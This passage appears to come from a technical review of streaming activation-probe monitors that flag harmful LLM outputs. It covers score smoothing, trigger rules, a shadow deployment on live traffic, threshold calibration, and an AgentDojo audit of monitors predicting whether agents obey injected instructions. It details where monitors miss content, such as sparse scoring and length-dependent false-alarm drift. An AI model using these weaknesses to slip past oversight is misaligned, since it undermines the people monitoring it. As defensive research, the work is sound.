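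They tested smoothing and softmax weights separately and together on about 7,000 conversations that tried to obtain harmful information, using activations from Claude Sonnet 4. They set each probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how often a harmful answer went unflagged. Either change alone reduced the share of harmful answers missed, and using both reduced it most. Smoothing windows of about 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter and much longer windows did worse.

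Training directly on the streaming rule, with the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token, did worse than training with the softmax weights, even when training moved to the maximum gradually. This is possibly because each prediction then trains the probe on only one window, the highest-scoring so far. Matching the training rule to the run-time rule is therefore not always best. The test conversations had at most 20,000 tokens, so these results don't cover inputs as long as those in the Gemini study.

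### Requiring evidence from several windows

He et al. replace the softmax weights with the average of the 8 highest window scores, described earlier, and train the probe by comparing that average with the conversation's label. They use this rule only in training. At run time, the monitor uses an EMA with α = 0.1, so any improvement comes from a better probe direction, not from combining the scores differently.

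Their penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations gives each window a weight pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2), which is larger for more suspicious windows. The penalty is 0.01 times the weighted variance of the window logits:

penalty = 0.01 · Σₜ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σₜ pₜ, where μ = Σₜ pₜz̄ₜ / Σₜ pₜ

In the earlier harmless example, with 90 windows at −4 and ten at 3, the weighted variance is 12 and the penalty is 0.12, which is small next to the main loss of 3.05. Harmful conversations have no such penalty because their harmful content may occur in several separate places. Applying it to them made the results worse in most cases.

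The table shows the log-space AUROC on conversations about biology, averaged over two test sets. "Softmax-weighted windows" is the *Constitutional Classifiers++* training method.

| Training rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window attention | 56.5% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Softmax-weighted windows | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Softmax-weighted windows, with penalty | 69.0% | 63.2% | 72.8% |
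| Top 8 windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Top 8 windows, with penalty | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

On Llama, about 13 of the 17 points gained over the softmax-weighted probe come from averaging the top 8 windows, which spreads the training signal over more windows. About 3 more come from the penalty.

He and colleagues report that their method improves the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines. This figure is probably in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21% in the same comparison, so it barely reflected the improvement at a low false-positive rate.

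The gain depends on the subject. On chemistry, gains were only 1.7 to 2.8 points in the same kind of component test, compared with 1.6 to 7.9 points in He and colleagues' main results, and results on Llama varied by about 2.6 points between training runs. The largest gains came on a set of biology conversations in which harmful and harmless examples share much of their vocabulary.

The top-8 rule worked better than averaging 4 or 16 windows. Slower smoothing at run time also helped, with results getting steadily worse for both training methods as α rose from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Since 0.1 was the lowest value tested, an even slower average might do better. But He and colleagues' formula applies the EMA to logits that the window has already averaged, which increases the delay. In the delay example, the combination needs 22 harmful tokens to reach the threshold, compared with 12 for the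 window alone.

Smoothing the scores or requiring several windows doesn't prevent false flags when harmless text keeps the scores high for a long time. He and colleagues found that their probe still does worse in professional conversations full of technical terms, especially long ones. It also flagged advice about a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

### How often to score and what should trigger a stop

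In June 2026, Li and Xue tested several other choices on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small neural network to score each token from one middle layer, using labels from Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier.

Of the rules compared on complete responses, the max rule agreed best with Qwen3Guard's labels. The average of the three highest token scores and a rule based on 20-token windows came within 0.005 of it on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are unsafe) and recall (the TPR). The 90th percentile did much worse on long responses, as expected from the dilution calculations.

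For streaming, they separated the running score from the trigger, the condition that turns crossings into a stop. The options were:

- stop at the first crossing,
- stop after K crossings in total,
- stop after K crossings in a row,
- stop when a counter that rises with crossings and decays over time gets high enough, or
- stop when the total amount by which the scores exceed the threshold gets large enough.

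They also tried a higher threshold for the first tokens, to avoid false alarms while the model is starting its reasoning. They recorded the scores once, tested about 20,000 combinations of settings on them, and kept the combination with the highest F1 for each dataset. The published figures are the best of these results, so they probably overstate how well the settings would do on new text. The search also chose the score rule, trigger and threshold together, so the results don't measure how much the trigger contributed.

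The clearest result is that scoring every second token instead of every token kept F1 within one point on all three datasets and roughly halved the number of false positives on two of them. A simple explanation is that the monitor has half as many chances to cross the threshold, although the separately chosen settings could also explain part of the change. Li and Xue describe the method as a low-compute form of smoothing, but skipping tokens doesn't average anything.

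Scoring tokens less often misses more short passages. If the probe scores every 20th token, a ten-token passage has a 50% chance of containing a scored token. Measured F1 fell by 1.8 to 6.4 points when the interval rose from two tokens to five, and by 10 points or more at an interval of 20. At an interval of 100, recall was 0.19 to 0.27. Factual errors typically span five tokens, so an interval of ten would miss at least half of them if only the tokens inside the error had high scores.

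Li and Xue recommend scoring every second token, keeping the highest of the latest 10 scores as the running score, and stopping after a total of 20 crossings of a logit of 2. If the 10 scores are those of the latest 10 scored tokens, one isolated spike counts as ten crossings because it keeps the running score high for ten steps. Two spikes far apart would then stop a response, however long it is, but a single unbroken run of high scores would have to be at least 21 tokens long to do so. These settings may suit responses that are unsafe throughout, but they would miss most short factual errors.

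*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) also uses a test rule that tolerates isolated spikes, requiring two unsafe predictions in a row. Its safeguard is a separate model that reads the text, not a probe, but the same rule works for probe scores. If 0.1% of harmless tokens cross the threshold independently, 63% of harmless 1,000-token responses contain at least one crossing, but only about 0.1% contain two in a row. If the overall rate is the same but each crossing has a 50% chance of being followed by another, 39% contain at least one crossing and 22% contain two in a row. Requiring two in a row therefore helps much less when scores are correlated.

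Kavumba and colleagues measured when their models stopped 813 unsafe responses. The largest model stopped 92.6% of them by the end of the sentence in which the unsafe content began, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless responses chosen to resemble unsafe ones. In 91% of the unsafe responses, the unsafe content began in the first sentence, so the test provides little evidence about harmful content that appears late. Li and Xue report that their monitor stopped about 92% of unsafe responses within the first fifth of the text on one dataset, which may have the same limitation.

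Their comparison with human labels used 500 safe and 500 unsafe responses. The default threshold gave a precision of 0.93 but a recall of 0.35. The threshold with the highest F1 gave a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.79, so it flagged about 20% of the safe responses. If one response in 1,000 were unsafe, the monitor would raise about 250 false alarms at this second threshold for every unsafe response it caught.

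### One month on real traffic

Public tests contain a far larger share of harmful text than real traffic does, so measurements on live traffic are valuable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their complete system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real conversations but did not act on its decisions. As the model wrote, the probe scored every conversation and sent those above a threshold to a larger classifier that reads the text. The final score was 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

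The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries, so about one escalation in 110 ended in a flag. The probe's false-alarm rate was probably close to 5.5%, because nearly all the traffic was presumably harmless. That would be far too high for a monitor that stops responses by itself, but it is workable for one that only selects conversations for closer review.

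Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", while the paper gives 0.05% as the share of all queries refused. The difference is small if harmful queries are rare, and the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05% under either description. Anthropic also says this is 87% lower than its original system's 0.38%, but the paper's own comparison lists 0.073% for the company's version of that earlier design, and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate systems without probes. The system with the probe needed much less compute than those two but had a slightly higher refusal rate.

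These figures show that a streaming probe with a second classifier can have a workable alarm rate on real traffic. They don't show which part of the design is responsible, because the system combined window training, softmax weights, activations from every layer, an EMA, a chosen threshold and a larger classifier, and Anthropic did not test another combining rule on the same traffic. They also don't show how many harmful conversations the system missed.

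The December 2025 figures don't show how the false-alarm rate varies with length. An escalation rate of 5.5% could mean that the probe escalates 5.5% of conversations at every length, or that it escalates 2% of the shortest 90% of conversations and 37% of the longest 10%. In the second case, a service that started to receive longer conversations would see its escalation rate and computing costs rise with no change to the monitor. Comparable figures from later deployments in 2026 are hard to find, so the December 2025 figures remain the best available measurement of a streaming probe on live traffic.

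## Setting the threshold and checking the alarm rate it produces

An operator who wants a particular false positive rate has to set the threshold using whole responses, because the share of harmless tokens above a threshold doesn't determine how many harmless responses are flagged. This requires a calibration set of harmless responses that weren't used to train the probe.

### An order statistic of whole-response scores

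The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every calibration response with the same combining rule that the monitor will use. For a streaming monitor, this is the highest running score.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Choose a rank r and use the r-th highest score as the threshold. The monitor flags a new response if its score is strictly higher.

Statisticians call the r-th highest value in a sample an order statistic. The method doesn't require estimating the correlation between tokens or assuming a shape for the score distribution, because each response contributes one number that already reflects the effects of both.

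With 1,000 responses and a target FPR of 5%, setting the threshold at the 51st-highest score leaves exactly 50 responses above it. The true FPR can still exceed 5%, because a threshold set this way is about as likely to be too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets, and the true FPR was below 5% in only about half of them. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

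### Why 59 responses are the minimum

Let c be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless responses exceed. A threshold gives an FPR above 5% only if it lies below c. The strictest threshold the sample offers is its highest score, which lies below c only if all m calibration scores do. Each score lies below c with probability 0.95, so for independent responses the probability that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. An operator who wants 95% confidence needs this to be at most 5%:

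0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

With 58 responses the chance of exceeding the target is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.9%. For a target α and an accepted chance δ of exceeding it, the general formula is m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α). At 95% confidence, a 1% target needs 299 responses and a 0.1% target needs 2,995. (Two of Tong and colleagues' own examples are swapped. A 10% target at 95% confidence needs 29 responses, not 45, and a 5% target at 90% confidence needs 45, not 29.)

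Larger calibration samples allow lower thresholds. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m calibration scores, the true FPR exceeds α when fewer than r of those scores lie above the score that a share α of all harmless responses exceed. The operator therefore picks the largest r for which the binomial probability of this is at most δ. The table gives that r at 95% confidence, along with the average true FPR it produces, r/(m + 1).

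| Harmless responses | Rank for a 5% limit | Average true FPR | Rank for a 1% limit | Average true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 1.7% | none | – |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0% | none | – |
| 372 | 12 | 3.2% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% | 5 | 0.5% |

A small calibration set therefore lowers the detection rate. In the Gaussian model, a monitor with a separation of 3 detects 91% of harmful responses at an FPR of 5%, but only 81% at 1.7%. Gao used 69 harmless calibration inputs for the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues. With its threshold set for a 5% FPR limit, the activation probe flagged 1.0% of the harmless test inputs and detected only half of the high-stakes ones.

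The responses must also be independent. Five answers to the same question may count for little more than one, so 59 answers to 12 questions are not enough. Gao applied this strictly to ST-WebAgentBench, a test of AI agents that use websites, by counting each task template as one unit. That left 23 harmless units for calibration, fewer than the 29 that a 10% limit requires. In that case his procedure sets an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87. Gao points out that the resulting false-positive rate of zero is mechanical and not a success.

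A weaker guarantee, which limits only the FPR averaged over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, needs just 19 responses for a 5% limit and 99 for 1%. But if the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, the true FPR is above 5% in 38% of calibration sets and above 10% in 14%. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the monitor for months probably cares more about the FPR of that one threshold than about the average.

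### One threshold at several lengths

Both guarantees apply to the mix of lengths in the calibration set, not to each length separately, so a single threshold can be badly wrong at some lengths. A threshold set on short responses is too low for long ones under the max rule and too high for them under the mean rule.

*How Short Is Too Short?* gives a formula for this drift when the score is an average over tokens. Its scores come from detectors of AI-generated text and not from probes, but the same algebra applies to the mean of a probe's logits. Suppose that the threshold gives the target FPR at length n₀, and that z is the corresponding number of standard deviations (2.33 for 1%). The threshold is then μ(n₀) + zσ/√(ρn₀). Here μ(n) is the average token score in harmless text of length n, σ is the standard deviation of token scores, and ρ is the effective number of independent tokens divided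 by the actual number. At length n, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√(ρn), so the FPR is

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ( z√(n/n₀) + √(ρn) · (μ(n₀) − μ(n))/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If harmless text has the same average score at every length, the second term is zero and the correlation between tokens no longer matters. The table uses this case for the mean rule and independent stretches of text for the max rule, with a threshold set for a 1% FPR at 200 tokens.

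| Response length | FPR, max rule | FPR, mean rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.25% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 400 | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | below 0.0001% |
| 5,000 | 22% | practically 0 |

The mean rule raises few false alarms on long responses, but it also misses harmful ones. Suppose that harmful content raises every token's score by 0.1σ and that token scores are independent. The threshold set at 200 tokens is 0.164σ, and it detects 18% of harmful 200-token responses. At 5,000 tokens, harmful responses have average scores between about 0.07σ and 0.13σ, so almost none cross that threshold. A threshold suited to 5,000 tokens, 0.033σ, would detect nearly all of them.

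The formula's second term can make the false-positive rate fall on shorter texts instead of rise. The earlier 29.4% rate, from applying a threshold set for a 5% rate at 200 tokens to 10-token texts, was measured with Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' predictions. Its average score on human text was the same at every length, and the formula gives 36%. For a detector based on log-likelihood, the average for human text was −5.48 at 10 tokens and −3.46 at 200, and the measured rate was only 1.0%. The paper tested no texts longer than 200 tokens. A probe's average score on harmless text may also shift with length, so a developer should measure it before relying on the simple version of the formula.

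Calibrating the overall false positive rate (FPR) also left it uneven across response lengths for monitors that read activations. Garg and colleagues set their thresholds to give a 5% FPR on validation data, but found that most false alarms on S-Eval came from the longest fifth of safe responses. This pattern was less consistent on WildGuard.

### Length bands

The most direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) does this to detect AI-generated text, setting each threshold from the calibration texts in that length interval. If the calibration and deployment texts in each interval come from the same distribution, this controls the false positive rate in every interval and therefore overall.

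*How Short Is Too Short?* set a separate threshold at each of six lengths, which gave average false positive rates (FPRs) between 4.93% and 5.02% for a 5% target, across three detectors and 300 random splits of the data. A single threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens gave FPRs much further from the target. For Binoculars, the FPR was 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

Length bands that each span a doubling suit the max rule fairly well, because its FPR roughly doubles from the short end to the long end. The mean rule needs narrower bands, because if its FPR is 1% in the middle of a band that spans a doubling, it is 2.5% at the short end and 0.3% at the long end.

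Each band needs its own calibration responses. Seven doubling bands cover 100 to 12,800 tokens, and setting a 1% limit in each takes 7 × 299 = 2,093 harmless responses. If the operator wants 95% confidence that all seven limits hold, each band needs 492 responses, or 3,444 in total. If only 1% of traffic falls in the longest band, an operator who samples at random has to collect about 30,000 responses to get 299 from that band, so it's better to sample each band separately.

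A length band can be well calibrated and still detect too little to be useful. *How Short Is Too Short?* measures each band's detection rate on separate data and withholds verdicts if the upper confidence bound on that rate is below a chosen floor. With a floor of 80%, it withheld verdicts at every length, because the best detector caught only 59% of AI-written texts even at 200 tokens. For a max-rule probe looking for short errors, the longest bands would be the ones to fail such a test.

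Length bands don't correct for subject matter either. At 50 tokens, the paper's threshold for the log-likelihood detector flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news articles.

### A threshold that depends on length

A formula can replace the bands. For the mean rule, subtracting the average score on harmless outputs and multiplying by √n is enough to give every length the same noise level. For the max rule, the threshold has to rise with length at a rate that depends on the tail of the token-score distribution.

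A formula that sets the threshold by length needs fewer responses because it shares data across lengths, but it can be wrong. If token scores have an exponential tail and the operator assumes they are Gaussian, the operator would raise the threshold by 0.7 standard deviations between 200 and 5,000 tokens when it should rise by 3.2. The FPR at 5,000 tokens would then be about 11.5%, compared with 22% without any correction and a target of 1%. Fitted normal curves can also set the threshold too high. *How Short Is Too Short?* reports that they gave FPRs of 1.1% to 3.2% for Binoculars when the target was 5%.

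The operator can limit the effect of a poor formula by fitting it on one set of harmless responses and calibrating on another. If the formula gives a threshold c(n) for length n, the adjusted score is S − c(n), and an order statistic of the adjusted scores in the calibration set gives the final correction. This guarantees the overall FPR even if the formula is poor, and the formula affects only the balance between short and long responses. A 1% limit then requires 299 calibration responses in addition to those used for fitting.

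This approach also suits streaming, where the threshold can't depend on the final length because that isn't known while the model is writing. The threshold can instead depend on t, the number of tokens so far. For each calibration response, the operator records the largest amount by which the running score exceeds c(t) at any t, then sorts those amounts.

### Calibrating on the deployment mix

Drawing the calibration responses at random from real traffic and using one threshold requires the least data. This controls the overall FPR with 59 responses for a 5% limit or 299 for a 1% limit, but the FPR can still vary widely with response length.

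Suppose that 90% of responses have 200 tokens and 10% have 5,000, and that the max rule's threshold gives an overall FPR of 1%. If stretches of text trigger false alarms independently and at the same rate, the FPR is 0.3% for the short responses and 7.3% for the long ones, so long responses cause nearly three quarters of the false alarms. If their share of the traffic grew to 20%, the overall FPR would rise to 1.7% without any change to the monitor.

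| Remedy | What it controls | Harmless responses for a 1% limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bands | FPR in each band | 299 per band | Long responses may be scarce |
| Length formula, then calibration | Overall FPR, and each length if the formula fits | 299, plus a set for fitting | A wrong tail leaves some lengths off target |
| Deployment mix | Overall FPR | 299 | Uneven across lengths, and changes with the mix |

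Calibrating on short texts alone, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini, controls neither the overall rate nor the rate on long inputs.

### Calibrating a monitor that checks every step

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues calibrate a monitor that flags a sequence if any step crosses a single threshold. They calibrate on complete sequences, so the threshold accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm. They compare a guarantee on the average false positive rate with a stricter one that holds for most calibration sets.

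Their scores mostly come from separate models that check the output, not from probes. One test used solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, scored at each reasoning step. Another used conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful answers, and a third used single replies with harmful content. Both calibration methods kept false alarms within the guaranteed limits. The simple threshold detected about as many failures as some monitors that learn a separate statistical model for each step, and it detected them earlier. On the mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average.

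Calibration couldn't make up for a weak score. The researchers also scored Mistral's solutions by the lowest token probability in each step, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this score detected around half of the wrong solutions, while the separate checking model detected more than 90%.

The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms. The operator calibrates on harmful responses and picks the highest threshold that still catches enough of them. By the same reasoning as before, it takes at least 59 harmful responses to establish with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. The operator then doesn't directly control the false-alarm rate, which was high in the mathematics test when the limit on misses was strict.

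The researchers see an advantage in not needing calibration data that cover every length well. This holds for the overall alarm rate, but the rate on long sequences can still be far off target. The researchers acknowledge that a single threshold doesn't account for any systematic change in scores from step to step, and suggest separate thresholds for each step as future work.

### What happened when Gao locked the thresholds

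Gao tested whether calibrated thresholds hold up on new data. His main experiment used AgentDojo, which measures whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data their tools return. The monitors scored the agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at its first step after reading such an instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out.

The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts crossed the threshold, and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts did. Gao had 100 cases for setting thresholds, so he used the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. He fixed both before running the test, which contained 75 cases with safe attempts and 38 with unsafe ones. (31 cases had both.)

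| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 5% setting | Detections at 5% setting | False alarms at 10% setting | Detections at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.92 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Last-token activation | 0.80 | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and task information | 0.79 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Last-token activation and text | 0.80 | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |

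The mean-activation monitor had the highest AUROC but detected nothing at the 5% setting. At least two of the 100 safe calibration cases must have scored as high as every unsafe attempt in the test, and a few such cases have little effect on AUROC. The monitor's AUROC of 0.92 was calculated over single attempts and the other three over whole cases, so it is not directly comparable with them.

The other three monitors, by contrast, had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%, although their thresholds were meant to keep the rates below 10%. Gao calculates that the last-token monitor would have had 14 or more false alarms only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets used different user tasks, which probably caused the extra false alarms. The calibration guarantee is correct, but it doesn't cover such a difference.

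Gao labels the result insufficiently supported because the test had only 38 cases with unsafe attempts, and he had decided in advance that it needed at least 40. He also cautions that zero detections in 38 cases are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, that the experiment covers one model, one type of attack and four groups of tasks, and that every detection at the 5% setting came from the group that uses Slack, a workplace messaging service.

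The results also depend on the ten-attempt unit, which Gao describes as a stress test for systems that retry a task, not an estimate for an agent that runs once or a monitor that stops at its first alarm. When he recalibrated with only one attempt per case, the text monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% setting was 8.8% instead of 20%. Its detection rate at the 5% setting was 36% instead of 5%, although only 14 cases then had an unsafe attempt. None of these units is a token, so the audit doesn't measure how false alarms grow with response length.

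In a separate exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe only for performance at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% false-positive setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Training for a 5% false-positive rate made detection worse, so the change isn't a dependable improvement. Still, the 10% result shows that choosing between probes by AUROC can favor the one that works worse as an alarm.

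### Checking the rate on live traffic

An operator can often check the FPR after deployment without labelling any responses. If a share π of responses is harmful, the monitor flags a share of

FPR + π·(TPR − FPR)

of all traffic. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, this differs from the FPR by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a 1% target, the flagged share is therefore a good estimate, and the operator can calculate it separately for each length band. In a band with 10,000 responses, a 1% FPR should produce about 100 flags, give or take 20, so 220 flags would show that the threshold is wrong for that length or that the traffic has changed.

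At a target of 0.1%, harmful responses could cause as many flags as false alarms do, and someone has to read the flagged responses to tell them apart. The operator should also repeat the check whenever the monitored model, the probe or the typical response length changes, because the calibration responses then no longer represent the traffic.
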